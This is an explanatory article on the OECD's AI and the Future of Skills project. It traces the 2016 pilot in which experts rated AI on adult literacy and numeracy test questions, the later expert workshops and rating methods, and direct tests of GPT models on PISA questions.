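# The OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project: origins, aims and design

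## What is the project for, and why does it start from what AI can do?

AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS) is a project of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international organisation that gathers comparable data on its member countries and advises their governments. The project team measures what artificial intelligence (AI) and robots can do and compares this with what people can do. The work is meant to help governments decide what schools should teach and how workers should train while the technology is still changing.

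The team works in the Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI), a unit of the OECD's education directorate. CERI dates from 1968 and has its own budget, funded by member countries and voluntary contributions, according to the OECD's *Fostering evidence based policy* (2014). Its members nominate experts to a Governing Board, which oversees the work, according to the OECD's *Centre for Educational Research and Innovation* (2023).

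Stuart Elliott leads AIFS. His OECD biography lists a doctorate in economics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and postdoctoral training in cognitive psychology at Carnegie Mellon University. He directed the Board on Testing and Assessment at the US National Research Council for ten years, according to the author's note in Elliott (2017). He had tried out the project's central idea before he brought it to the OECD. For *Anticipating a Luddite Revival*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he sampled ten years of articles from two technical magazines, noted what the AI and robotic systems in them could do, and compared those capabilities with O\*NET, the US Labor Department's occupational database. He placed the systems at around level 4 on O\*NET's seven-point ability scales, and roughly 81% of jobs required nothing higher. He called the results only suggestive.

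In 2016, the OECD ran a pilot study in which computer scientists judged whether computers could answer questions from a test for adults. CERI launched AIFS in 2019. In his foreword to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), Andreas Schleicher, the director for education and skills, dates the pilot to 2017, the year the OECD published the results, but the project team's chapter in the same volume gives 2016.

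The Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science, paid for part of the pilot. The main outside funding Schleicher acknowledges for AIFS is a grant from the German Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs. He also thanks the CERI Governing Board for developing and guiding the programme. The German ministry also supports a wider OECD programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills (AI-WIPS). AIFS is the AI-WIPS work stream on assessing AI and robotics capabilities, while other OECD teams study how fast AI spreads and how it affects jobs.

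The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Its Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC) runs the Survey of Adult Skills, which tests working-age adults in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. Both programmes have governing bodies separate from CERI's. Schleicher describes the long-term aim of AIFS as a "PISA for AI".

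PIAAC questions imitate practical tasks from work and private life. *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work* (Elliott, 2018) describes two from the literacy test. One shows a web page about international telephone calls and asks when a caller needs a particular code. The other lists search results for books on genetically modified food and asks which book criticizes both sides of the controversy. On a scale of five difficulty levels, the telephone question is at Level 3 and the book question is at Level 4. The test rates adults on the same scale. An adult at Level 3 correctly answers about two-thirds of Level 3 questions, more than 90% of Level 2 questions, and less than 30% of Level 4 questions.

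### The case for measuring capability first

In the opening chapter of the 2021 volume, Révai, Staneva and Baret set out the two questions that guide the project. Which human capabilities will AI and robots still be unable to match over the next few decades? What education and training would allow most people to develop some work-related capabilities that these machines lack? The word "most" matters because some people will always outperform a machine at something, but a labour market needs work for nearly everyone.

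Elliott's 2018 essay gives the fullest reasoning behind these questions. It sets aside the usual worry about the number of jobs because an economy can rebuild itself around whatever work is left for people, and in principle it does not matter which work that is. Agriculture, for example, employed about 80% of workers two centuries ago and employs only a few percent today. The kind of work left matters a great deal for education, however, because training a workforce for harder tasks is much more difficult than training it for easier ones, and may in some cases be impossible. Nineteenth-century mechanisation did away with skilled craftwork and left standardised tasks, but a future technology could replace standardised tasks and leave skilled work. Elliott concludes that AI will resemble earlier technologies if most people can learn to do what it cannot, and that otherwise its effects will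 be different.

Literacy shows how the test works. In 2012 half of working-age Americans scored at Level 2 or below in PIAAC, and only 12% reached Level 4 or 5. A computer that reads at Level 1 would threaten few of them, since few read that badly. Only a small minority would read better than a computer at Level 3. More and better schooling would help, but there are limits to what any country has achieved. In Finland 22% of adults reach the top two levels, and in Japan 23% do. Even among Finns and Japanese with post-secondary education, the share is only 36% or 37%. In the United States adult literacy had fallen since a similar test in 1994. So if jobs shifted towards Level 4 reading, most workers could not reach that level within a few decades.

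The same comparison is needed for every other major skill. Elliott doubted that social skills are safe from automation, which people often assume because they think humans are good at them and machines are not. Machines could already recognise faces and answer direct requests, and many people are bad at calming an angry customer or conducting a delicate negotiation. When he wrote, nobody had compared machines and people carefully enough to say where machines fell within the range of human ability.

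Timing is another reason to start from what AI can do. A child who enters school today will still be working several decades from now, and school systems change slowly. Techniques that work in a laboratory have also tended to take a long time to reach the workplace. The report on the pilot, *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017), puts the usual delay for a new production technology at one or more decades. Measuring what AI can do in research settings should therefore warn governments of what employers may later automate, though Elliott feared that a decade or two of warning might be too little for education.

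This last part of the case depends on how long the delay is, and the evidence for a long one comes from older technologies. The OECD has since shortened its own horizon from the few decades in the guiding questions. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), a working paper that compares AI with the requirements of occupations, looks 5 to 10 years ahead. A measure of AI capability is at least as necessary over this shorter period, but it is more useful for retraining adults than for redesigning the schooling of children who will start work after 2040.

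### What goes wrong when experts rate whole jobs

Economists had mostly started with jobs or tasks and asked which ones machines could take over. Révai and colleagues call this the task-based approach and trace it to a 2003 study by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who argued that computers could replace people only in routine tasks, meaning those that follow explicit rules. Computers later learned to translate and drive, which do not fit that description. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) therefore assumed instead that, with enough data, machines could do almost any task except those that run into one of three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

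Their procedure had two steps. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, working from the job descriptions and task lists in O\*NET. An occupation counted as automatable only if they considered all of its tasks automatable, and they labelled only the occupations about which they felt most confident. They then described each occupation by nine O\*NET variables that stand for the bottlenecks, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and trained a statistical model on the 70 labels. The model converts the nine variables into a score, *f*, and the score into a probability:

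P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of zero means a 50% probability of automation, and a higher score means a higher probability. Frey and Osborne used the model to extend the labels to all 702 occupations in their data. The model put 47% of US jobs in the high-risk group, where the probability is above 70%.

The people who trained the model had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave servers a 94% chance of automation, as the American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* points out. Frey and Osborne wanted the O\*NET variables to correct mistakes in the hand labels. However, there was no independent record of which occupations machines could do, so readers can't tell whether the label or the model was wrong about servers.

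Révai and colleagues found five gaps in studies of this type, though not every study has all of them:

- Raters work from vague descriptions of skills or tasks, which leave out details they need in order to judge whether AI could do them. O\*NET's task descriptions are single lines.
- A judgement about an entire job mixes tasks that AI can do with tasks that it cannot.
- Such a judgement takes knowledge of AI and knowledge of how jobs are designed, and no expert has both.
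- Researchers give too little information about who the experts were, how they chose them and what the experts specialised in.
- Researchers also give too little information about their exact method and the rating process. Frey and Osborne, for example, do not report how far their raters agreed.

A single automation risk for an occupation can cover tasks that differ in how easily they can be automated. Frey and Osborne's model gives bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% risk, which applies both to entering an invoice and to settling a dispute over it with a supplier. But according to the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), most of these clerks also do things such as dealing with people face to face, which seemed unlikely to be automated soon without extraordinary effort and cost.

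Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, tried to fix this. They used PIAAC, which asks workers what they do in their own jobs, to estimate the risk for individual jobs, whereas Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation alike. The estimated share of US jobs at high risk fell from 47% to 9%. Both figures are based on the same expert labels, so the difference comes from how the researchers described the work, not from any new finding about machines. Indices of exposure to AI still vary widely with the method, as *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), notes.

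Looking at tasks instead of jobs does not fully solve the problem either, because a single task usually draws on several capabilities. Settling the disputed invoice takes language, arithmetic and some tact, and AI may be good at one of these and poor at another. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) adds that a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, far too many to give policy makers a clear picture of progress in AI, whereas there are only a few basic capabilities.

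AIFS therefore separates the two judgements. Computer scientists assess what AI can do, without needing to know how an employer organises an office, and other researchers can match the results to occupations afterwards. In the pilot, the experts rated AI on individual test questions, which are much more precise than the descriptions in O\*NET. Because large samples of adults have taken the same test, the ratings also show how many people outperform AI. A list of capabilities can also help researchers think about jobs that do not exist yet, because it is not tied to today's occupations.

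### Capability is not adoption

Knowing what AI can do does not establish what employers will do. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn give several reasons why a machine that could do a task may never be used for it. There may be legal or ethical obstacles, the machine may cost more than the worker, and workers may switch to other tasks when the division of labour changes. They also point out that in Autor, Levy and Murnane's model firms replaced workers when machines were cheaper, while Frey and Osborne considered only technical feasibility. More accurate measures of capability still leave out prices. The effect on wages is even more uncertain, since a tool that takes over part of a job may make the person who does the rest more productive.

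The project team concedes that AI capability alone does not predict employment. Elliott wrote in 2017 that the pilot did not provide a complete basis for forecasting employment, and that industry never widely adopts some new technologies. The OECD says its AI Capability Indicators, the nine scales it published in 2025, do not predict whether AI will replace workers. They show where AI could technically perform key tasks, which helps researchers see where to look for economic, regulatory or ethical barriers. *The OECD AI exposure measure* likewise describes potential exposure and says actual effects depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice. The team argues that capability is one input among several but has to come first, because nobody can study the barriers to using a technology without knowing what it can do.

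That division of labour is reasonable, and it works better for education than for employment forecasts. To forecast how many clerks will lose their jobs in three years, a ministry mainly needs data on costs and adoption. Curriculum planning looks much further ahead, and in that time machine prices can fall and regulations can change.

The reply has weak points, and Elliott did not always keep to it. His 2017 report concludes that demand will fall overall for workers whose PIAAC skills are no better than a computer's, with lower employment in some cases and lower wages in others. That may well be right, but it is a claim about labour markets, and it depends on assumptions about costs and new kinds of work that tests of AI cannot supply.

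Comparison with human abilities can also miss automation that does a task differently from people. In *Anticipating a Luddite Revival*, Elliott gives the example of the cotton gin, which removed seeds from cotton without copying the finger movements of the people who had done it by hand. Frey and Osborne describe how Kiva Systems, a robotics company, got round the difficulty of robot navigation in warehouses by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. A scale of human-like dexterity or vision would have rated these machines poorly, even though they did the work. So a low score for AI on some ability is weaker protection for a job than it seems, at least where an employer can redesign the task.

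The second guiding question needs different evidence. Measures of AI can show how good people would have to be at a skill to stay ahead, but finding out whether most people can reach that level requires research into teaching and learning. For this reason, Elliott asked in 2018 for psychologists, testing experts and educators to join the computer scientists and economists. Even if AI does something well, schools shouldn't necessarily stop teaching it. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* (2025) suggests that some learning goals may lose relevance as AI improves, but leaves societies to choose according to their values. A country may decide that every child should learn to read a difficult text for reasons that have little to do with the labour market.

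## What did the 2016 pilot study test and find?

For the pilot, the Russell Sage Foundation awarded Elliott $26,740 to hold a meeting at which experts would compare the skills of computers with those of adults in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. According to the foundation's *Comparing the Skill Levels of Computers with the Skills Possessed By Adults*, the comparison would also help define the minimum skills adults need to compete with computers. The foundation hosted the meeting, which lasted two days.

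Eleven computer scientists rated the PIAAC questions. They worked in fields such as natural language processing, commonsense reasoning and computer vision, and were recommended by other computer scientists or by social scientists who study AI and the economy. Elliott considered them prominent enough to know the state of the art, but 11 people chosen by recommendation are not a representative sample of the field. Elliott also thanks four people who reviewed the questions but did not rate them: Charles Fadel, Michael Handel, Alistair Nolan of the OECD, and Frank Levy, one of the economists whose 2003 study began the task-based approach.

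### From a test question to a proficiency level

The computer scientists first agreed to judge techniques that researchers had already demonstrated, whether or not a working product existed, as Elliott explains in his 2018 essay for Issues in Science and Technology. They could assume that a team would adapt these techniques to PIAAC, with a limit of about a year's work by several people and at most $1 million. A large company might spend that much to automate reading tasks its staff perform often. Each expert then rated the questions Yes, Maybe or No, and the group discussed their ratings.

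The Level 3 question about international telephone calls contains the calling code, so a program can get close to the answer by searching the web page for that code, without understanding much of the text. An expert therefore has good reason to think AI could answer it. In the Level 4 question about books on genetically modified food, no keyword leads to the book that criticizes both sides, so a program has to understand the question and every description. The experts thought this was still too difficult for AI.

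Elliott combined the experts' ratings by averaging them on each question and then across questions, so that every opinion counted. In the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), the project team reanalysed the ratings with a majority rule. A question counts as solvable if more experts said Yes than No, and AI's score is the share of solvable questions. The two rules can give very different results. If seven out of ten experts say Yes to every question, the average is 70% but the majority score is 100%.

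Researchers can compare these scores with adults' scores because, as the OECD explains, PIAAC places questions and people on the same 500-point scale. For example, an adult at Level 3 or above can reliably answer the telephone question.

PIAAC also records how often people read or calculate at work, so computers can be compared with workers who use these skills on the job. Computers that perform at Level 3 would match the reading of a Level 3 worker who reads every day at work, while computers at Level 2 would still be behind. The number of workers counted as exposed therefore depends on the level chosen for computers.

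### How well computers scored

According to the OECD, the ratings showed computers performing about as well as adults at Level 2 in all three skills. For literacy, Elliott tested whether this depended on how he combined the ratings. He left out questions on which an expert was unsure, then used only questions with high agreement, then removed the experts with the most extreme views. The result was Level 2 each time.

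He also looked for a reasonable upper bound on computers' performance. In one analysis he counted a literacy question as solvable if at least three experts thought so, in case only a few of them knew about a new technique. In another he used three experts' ratings of what computers would be able to do ten years later. Both analyses put computers close to Level 3.

Under the majority rule, AI in 2016 could answer all of the easiest literacy questions, 71% of those at Level 2, 48% at Level 3 and 20% at Level 4 and above. The table compares AI's overall scores with those of adults, using OECD figures. AI's 2016 numeracy score is calculated from the 66% the OECD reports for 2021, which was 14 percentage points lower than in 2016.

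| | Literacy questions answered correctly | Numeracy questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI in 2016, by majority of experts | 55% | about 80% |
| Adults at Level 2 | 41% | 52% |
| Adults at Level 3 | 67% | 74% |
| Adults at Level 4 | 86% | 90% |

In literacy, AI falls about halfway between adults at Level 2 and adults at Level 3, which fits Elliott's estimates fairly well. The numeracy figure would put AI ahead of adults at Level 3, but the original analysis put it at Level 2.

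The experts disagreed widely about numeracy. Ernest Davis's ratings averaged 19% and Jerry Hobbs's averaged 98%. About half of the numeracy questions drew three or more uncertain answers, compared with about 40% in literacy. The OECD notes that votes on the harder numeracy questions were so evenly split that a single vote usually decided the majority. Averaging the ratings instead can hide disagreement, because split ratings can produce a score near 50%, which looks like middling performance. The project team later suspected that the 2016 group had overrated AI in numeracy, because little research then existed on mathematical problems like those in PIAAC.

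The 2023 report does not cover problem solving, so only the original analysis supports that result. The literacy result deserves the most confidence of the three.

### What the 62% figure means

Elliott's best-known result comes from combining the ratings with data on work. In OECD countries, 62% of workers used the PIAAC skills every day at a level that computers were close to reproducing. Another 13% used them every day at a higher level than computers, and the remaining 25% did not use them daily.

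The headline depends heavily on how "close" is defined. In a blog post of 27 October 2017, Elliott puts the level at Level 3, which is at or above the proficiency of 89% of adults. The headline therefore uses his upper bound rather than his central estimate, which was Level 2. In later OECD figures for literacy alone, about 32% of workers read daily at work and are below Level 3, and another 27% read daily and are at Level 3. Computers therefore match 59% of workers in reading if the threshold is Level 3, but 32% if it is Level 2.

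Andreas Schleicher stated the result more strongly than the evidence allowed. In his foreword to Elliott's report, he wrote that two-thirds of workers used these skills at a level "on a par with that of computers". In his foreword to the OECD's 2021 volume, he wrote that AI had already outperformed most humans on basic information processing in 2017. But no AI system had taken the test; eleven people had estimated how one might do if somebody spent a year building it.

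### Can education keep most people ahead?

Elliott also compared PIAAC with a similar test from the 1990s. Workers at every literacy level had become more likely to use literacy at work, but in most OECD countries a smaller share of the workforce had high proficiency. Most of the increase in literacy use therefore came from workers with low or moderate proficiency. Economists had often concluded from wages that more people were doing highly skilled work, but Elliott argued that this was wrong for literacy. He expected computers to reverse the increase by taking over much of the reading that these workers did.

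As in his later essay, Elliott doubted that more education would keep most people ahead of computers. According to his blog post, even among adults with tertiary education, only 21% in literacy and 23% in numeracy were above the level that computers were close to reaching. Sweden did best in numeracy, with 36% of its tertiary-educated adults above that level. He knew of no education policy that had raised even half of a population above it.

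Elliott put the share of adults above the computer level at 11%, and more recent data give little reason to revise that figure. In the second round of PIAAC, 11.7% of adults in OECD countries reached Level 4 or above in literacy, according to a talk by Jean-François Rouet in GESIS's *Presentations from the PIAAC Conference 2025*.

Elliott concluded that within one or two decades most adults' job prospects would depend increasingly on skills that PIAAC does not measure. Several readers replied to his 2018 essay in *Skills for Future Workers*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Daniel Goroff objected that Elliott treated the amount of work as fixed, and noted that demand for bank tellers rose after cash machines arrived. He added that being better than a machine at something does not guarantee anyone a job. For example, people can't all count on being employed for their empathy,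 even though machines are unlikely to have human empathy soon.

Goroff's first objection is only partly fair, since Elliott expected some of the affected workers to keep their jobs at lower wages. The second is harder to answer, because reading at Level 4 protects a worker only if an employer needs that kind of reading and will pay for it. Stefan Wolter, an economist at the University of Bern, suggested that education authorities should ask which goods and services people would rather buy from another human, a preference that testing AI on PIAAC questions cannot reveal.

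Elliott acknowledged that work also requires common sense, expert reasoning, vision, physical movement and social interaction, none of which the pilot assessed as a skill. He also left out the speed of adoption. He assumed adoption would take decades, which now looks too long for language skills, at least for the first stage. Five years after his report, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that anyone with a web browser could use without building a special system.

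### Where a test for people misleads about machines

A good score on a test may mean less for an AI system than for a person. An adult who can answer PIAAC's questions can usually handle similar tasks elsewhere. But developers can overfit an AI system, which means training it so narrowly that it excels on the test and fails on tasks that differ only slightly.

Nobody ran a system in the pilot, but the ground rules allowed the same problem. An expert could imagine a program that a team had spent a year fitting to PIAAC, and that program might be useless for a company's own documents. Arthur Graesser, one of the raters, wrote in his reply to Elliott's essay in Issues in Science and Technology that AI could do very specialised tasks even at Levels 3 to 5, but that a program that interprets problems in biology would not transfer to medicine.

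A poor score can also mislead, because tests for adults assume abilities that nearly all adults have. *PIAAC Sample Tasks*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, includes a simple numeracy item in which test-takers say how many real-life objects are in a picture. This tests counting in people, whereas a computer can count easily but must first recognise each object.

One PIAAC question asks people to count packaged bottles in an image. Most adults find it easy, yet the experts gave AI their lowest rating on it, because the packaging makes many of the bottles unrecognisable to a machine. The OECD concludes that the question on its own is a misleading measure of computer numeracy. Some experts suggested first listing the capabilities each question requires and then rating AI on each one, but they would have had to agree on the list.

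Overfitting makes AI look more capable than it is, while the bottles question makes it look worse at arithmetic than it is. These errors affect different questions, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### What three of the experts expected by 2026

Davis, Graesser and Kenneth Forbus also rated what AI would be able to do in 2026. By majority vote, they expected it to answer 91% of Level 3 literacy questions and 80% of those at Level 4 and above. In numeracy they expected 86% at Level 3 but only 40% at Level 4 and above.

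The three experts who made the projections for 2026 had been the most sceptical of the group about numeracy. Their numeracy projection of 40% was lower than what the full group thought AI could already do in 2016, as the OECD notes. If two of the three said Yes to a question, the majority rule counted it as fully solved, while averaging gave it two-thirds of a point. In literacy, the majority rule gives 80% on Level 4 questions, far above the fewer than 30% that an adult at Level 3 answers correctly, although Elliott had read the projections as performance close to Level 3.

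When the OECD repeated the exercise in 2021, most of the experts expected AI to answer every literacy and numeracy question by 2026. This later forecast has proved more accurate. AI systems now solve mathematical problems far harder than any in a test for ordinary adults, so 40% was much too low. They can also compare the arguments in several documents, as the book question requires, so the 80% for difficult reading now looks somewhat low.

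It is harder to judge whether AI can answer questions with pictures. PIAAC presents some numeracy problems as images, diagrams and maps, and success with text and symbols is not evidence that a system can count bottles through their packaging. A fair check of the projections would require testing current systems on the actual PIAAC questions, including those with pictures.

### From the pilot to a permanent project

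The OECD published the pilot's results on 27 October 2017. Elliott called the work a first step towards an ongoing programme and asked for the same comparison across all the skills people use at work. In his blog post that day, he wrote that the OECD was working on such a programme with the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which his byline gives as his affiliation.

Tim Schokker and Ted Reininga of the Dutch education ministry wrote a reply in Issues in Science and Technology supporting his 2018 call for a closer look at social skills. Reininga had reviewed the draft of the 2017 report.

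CERI, whose Governing Board had commented on the pilot throughout, launched AIFS in 2019. The National Academies do not appear in the acknowledgements of the OECD's 2021 volume. For that volume, Davis, Forbus and Graesser, who had made the projections for 2026, each wrote a chapter on how to assess AI.

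## What did the expert workshops change about how AI should be measured?

The 2021 volume grew out of an online workshop on 5 and 6 October 2020. To extend the pilot's comparison to all the skills people use at work, the team needed a taxonomy (an ordered list of skills) and tests to match. According to the OECD, the participants compared taxonomies and tests from education, work and personality psychology, and from research on young children, animals and adults with neuropsychological impairments. Elliott writes in *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, the volume's closing chapter, that the team hoped to find a single taxonomy for the whole project.

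Psychology gave some grounds for that hope. Patrick Kyllonen presented taxonomies of the full range of human cognitive abilities, each with many tests. Psychologists derive these taxonomies by factor analysis. They give many people many tasks and look for groups of tasks on which the same people do well, which suggests a shared ability. Filip De Fruyt presented similar taxonomies for social and emotional skills, and Samuel Greiff and Jan Dörendahl reviewed educational tests such as PISA.

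The computer scientists returned to a problem from the pilot: a good test score is weaker evidence of wider ability in a machine than in a person. A test samples only part of an ability. Examiners can infer the rest in people because human abilities go together in familiar ways, but a machine's abilities may not follow the same patterns.

Ernest Davis and Richard Granger gave examples of AI systems that failed after seemingly small changes to a task. In one example from Davis's chapter of the OECD volume, a system can mistake a picture of a pig for an airliner after changes too slight for the human eye to notice. José Hernández-Orallo pointed out that AI researchers had often used human tests anyway, because so many were available and they covered such a wide range.

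Tests for adults also assume some abilities, as the bottles question had shown in the pilot. Common sense is another of these, and AI systems often lacked it. Kenneth Forbus named two other gaps, learning from a single example and knowledge of one's own past experience. As a partial remedy, some psychologists suggested tests for small children and animals, which assume less. Lucy Cheke and her colleagues had already adapted some of these tests for AI.

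### Elliott's framework

Elliott gave up on the single taxonomy and sorted the proposed tests along two dimensions. One is whether a test comes from the study of people or targets known weaknesses of AI. The other is whether it isolates a single capability or sets a whole task that needs several. Guillaume Avrin, who evaluated AI systems at France's national testing laboratory, explained that single capabilities and whole tasks both need testing. A system can fail a task because one capability is too weak or because its capabilities do not work together, and only separate tests can distinguish these causes.

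Elliott used language as an example and picked four tests from the workshop papers:

- A vocabulary test, written for people, isolates knowledge of words.
- A Winograd schema, written for AI, asks what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone does not settle it. In "the jar did not fit in the box because it was too big", a reader needs to know something about jars and boxes to see that "it" is the jar.
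- A PISA reading task requires a student to understand a passage, reason about it and write an answer.
- A work sample from German vocational training takes several hours. The trainee builds a working module from technical drawings and discusses the job aloud with examiners.

The framework was a sensible guide to which tests to collect, but it gave no rule for combining their results, and a system might pass the vocabulary test yet be useless for practical work. Elliott conceded this, describing the framework as perhaps a "comprehensive" synthesis in Arthur Graesser's sense, one that adds approaches together without a unifying theory. Graesser also asked whether human performance was the right standard, or whether researchers should compare both people and machines with an ideal solution. Elliott left that question for the next stage.

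### Literacy went up and numeracy went down

In March 2021 the team met specialists in collecting expert judgement. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe two basic ways to do this in their chapter of the project's second volume. A small group can talk until it agrees, or researchers can average the separate answers of a larger number of people. The team mostly used a version of the Delphi method, which combines the two. Experts rate the questions on their own, see how the group rated them, discuss the differences and then revise their ratings. Several experts said in the meetings that they would now answer differently, but nobody revised their ratings, so the published percentages reflect the experts' views before the discussion.

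In December 2021, eleven computer scientists repeated the PIAAC exercise for literacy and numeracy. They rated their confidence that AI could answer each question from 0% to 100%, in steps of 25, instead of answering Yes, Maybe or No. To compare the results with 2016, the team counted 75% and above as Yes and 25% and below as No.

The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) reports that, by majority vote, experts judged that AI could now answer 80% of the literacy questions, up from 55%. Developers had built the first large language models in the meantime, which is consistent with the increase. The experts expected AI to answer about two-thirds of the Level 3 questions and 70% of the harder ones, whereas a person who scored two-thirds at Level 3 would do far worse at Level 4. The 70% figure is uncertain because there were few harder questions, but the results show the kind of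 uneven profile that the computer scientists had warned about.

The numeracy score fell by 16 percentage points at Level 3 and by 35 points at Level 4 and above, although computers had not become worse at mathematics. Five of the eleven experts had rated AI negatively on almost every question and four had rated it mostly positively, so one vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable.

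The instructions asked for a single system that could handle the whole test, but some experts imagined a separate narrow program for each type of question, while others imagined one general system that could also answer similar questions outside the test. A narrow program is easier to build, so the experts who had one in mind gave higher ratings. This difference mattered less in literacy because the questions are mostly text and resemble problems that AI researchers already worked on. Numeracy questions come in many more formats, so it mattered more which system an expert had in mind. The OECD estimated that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy, but could only give a range of 57% to 88% for numeracy.

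The team rewrote the instructions after another meeting in March 2022. Experts now received a description of what the test measures, with nine sample questions. They had to sketch one system for the entire test and then rate that system on each question. They could assume the budget of a major commercial project, because most had found the original $1 million unrealistic. They could also ignore trivial obstacles, such as having to click on an answer.

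In September 2022, four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI tried out the new instructions on the numeracy test. They all understood which questions the system had to handle and largely agreed in discussion, but their ratings still differed. The most optimistic expert argued that a development team could build such a system in less than a year. The most pessimistic also thought a system would probably pass the test within a year, but he rated AI as it stood that month, when no system could.

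The standard deviation of the experts' average ratings, a measure of how far apart they were, fell from 35.1 points in 2021 to 24.0 in 2022. It was 22.3 in the pilot and between 14.5 and 17.3 in the literacy and science studies. The new instructions may explain some of the drop, but the team changed the instructions and the raters at the same time, and four people are too few to separate the two effects. The group's overall judgement on numeracy hardly changed.

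### Would more experts have given a different answer?

The project drew repeatedly on a small group of experts. Fifteen computer scientists took part in the two rounds of the PIAAC repeat, according to the OECD. At least four of them had rated AI in the pilot, and six had written chapters for the 2021 volume. Forbus and Hernández-Orallo were also among the five "Critical Friends" whom the OECD thanks for advising on that volume. Using the same experts makes results easier to compare over time, but any blind spots they share will affect every study.

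In response, the project ran an experiment. In June 2022 it asked for ratings of AI on 20 published PISA science questions, first from 12 of its regular experts and then from a larger group who answered an online survey without talking to one another. Baret and colleagues report that the larger group was hard to recruit. Of the 170 experienced researchers and 19 graduate students the team approached, 63 showed interest and 33 finished the survey, including 15 students. The team offered some of the experienced researchers €800. More than half of those offered only the money finished the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report.

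| Difficulty of the science questions | Average confidence of 12 regular experts | Average confidence of 33 new experts |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 62% | 53% |
| Levels 5 and 6 | 56% | 45% |

The OECD concluded that more experts do not add value and that small groups of familiar experts are good enough. The two groups gave similar results and found the same questions hard, but the regular experts were more confident at every level, by 11 points on the hardest questions.

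The new group was also not very independent of the old one. Of the 18 experienced researchers who finished the survey, 13 had been recommended by the regular experts. The chapter on the study lists 37 outside researchers as co-authors, and 12 of them came from the Universitat Politècnica de València, where Hernández-Orallo works. The study also used PISA science questions, which are mostly text, like the literacy questions on which experts already agreed fairly well. Nobody checked whether a large sample would have settled the argument over numeracy, where it was most needed.

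### Rating tasks from real occupations

Measuring AI on whole tasks was also part of the framework, so the team turned to the practical examinations used to certify workers. In July 2022, 12 experts rated AI and robots on 13 tasks from six occupations, taken from German and American tests. The tasks included moving a paralysed patient, for nurses, and reviewing and summarising a set of emails, for office assistants. The experts' average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92%, as Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. At least seven of the experts agreed that AI could do four of the tasks and that it could not do five others, but there was no such majority on the remaining four.

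AI did best on written questions that mainly required looking things up, and worst where the work needed fine control of the hands or contact with a human body. Experts also saw long tasks as difficult, because a robot may manage each step well enough, but small errors add up and can spoil the result.

The task descriptions may have influenced the ratings. Experts gave AI an average of 35% for a manicure, which had a short description, and 19% for a chemical hair wave, which had a long one. A manicure may be easier and safer to automate, but a short description can also leave out difficulties. One task was to make a three-dimensional computer model of a part, but the description didn't specify whether the part was a cup or a car. Some experts searched the internet to find out what the jobs involved.

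In September the team tried a method that some experts had suggested during the pilot, which was to list the capabilities a task needs and rate AI on each. The team dropped four of the 13 tasks, two of them because they were written questions. For the other nine, experts used a list of 18 capabilities, each with three levels, from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. They chose the level AI had reached and the level a human worker needs.

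This did not work well either. Experts found the categories vague and the scale confusing, especially its references to "human-level" performance, and many answered "Don't know". They also could not tell whether to rate AI's general ability or its ability in that job. To summarise the results, Kalamova calculated the share of capabilities on which AI met or exceeded the human requirement. This treats every capability as equally important, so a nursing robot could score well without being able to lift a patient safely. Kalamova acknowledges that meeting most requirements may not be enough.

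The experts wanted clear definitions, concrete examples and at least five levels for most capabilities. The project later adopted five-level scales.

### Testing a system instead of asking about it

In 2023 the project commissioned researchers to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models from the family behind ChatGPT, on PISA questions in reading, mathematics and science. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT did better than students in reading and science, and that GPT-3.5 answered 73% of the reading questions. Schleicher's blog post *ChatGPT and PISA* reports that the share of mathematics questions answered correctly rose from 28% in March 2022 to 46% in March 2023, while the share in science rose from 65% to 85%.

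Developers have long since replaced both models, so these scores don't show what AI can do now. The method still matters because each answer is either correct or incorrect, so nobody has to agree on what kind of imaginary system to rate. The test also showed a large improvement in mathematics within a year, whereas the expert panels had reported a decline in numeracy over five years.

Sixteen of the science questions had also been in the survey, so the team could check the experts' ratings against GPT-3.5, which answered 12 of them correctly. The experts had given high ratings to 11 of those 12, and the other averaged 47%. Of the four questions the model got wrong, they had rated two as likely solvable, at 55% and 62%. The OECD took this as evidence that experts can judge the state of the art correctly, which is a generous reading. If an average above 50% counts as a Yes, the experts were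 right about 13 of the 16 questions, one more than if they had said Yes to everything.

This was not quite a fair test of the experts, though, because they had rated what a development team could build with existing techniques, while the researchers tested a model that nobody had adapted to PISA. Testing a model directly can also mislead. The 16 questions had been public for years, so some may have been in the model's training data, in which case its score would overstate its grasp of science.

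### Where expert judgement still has a place

The team at first preferred human tests to benchmarks, the standardised tests that AI researchers use to compare systems, because benchmarks tend to cover narrow tasks, often lack a human comparison and mean little to people outside the field. It changed its mind after the studies of 2021 and 2022. Expert ratings took more time and money than expected, which is a serious drawback for measurements that governments need every few years. The experts also kept citing benchmark results to justify their ratings, so it made sense to use those results directly.

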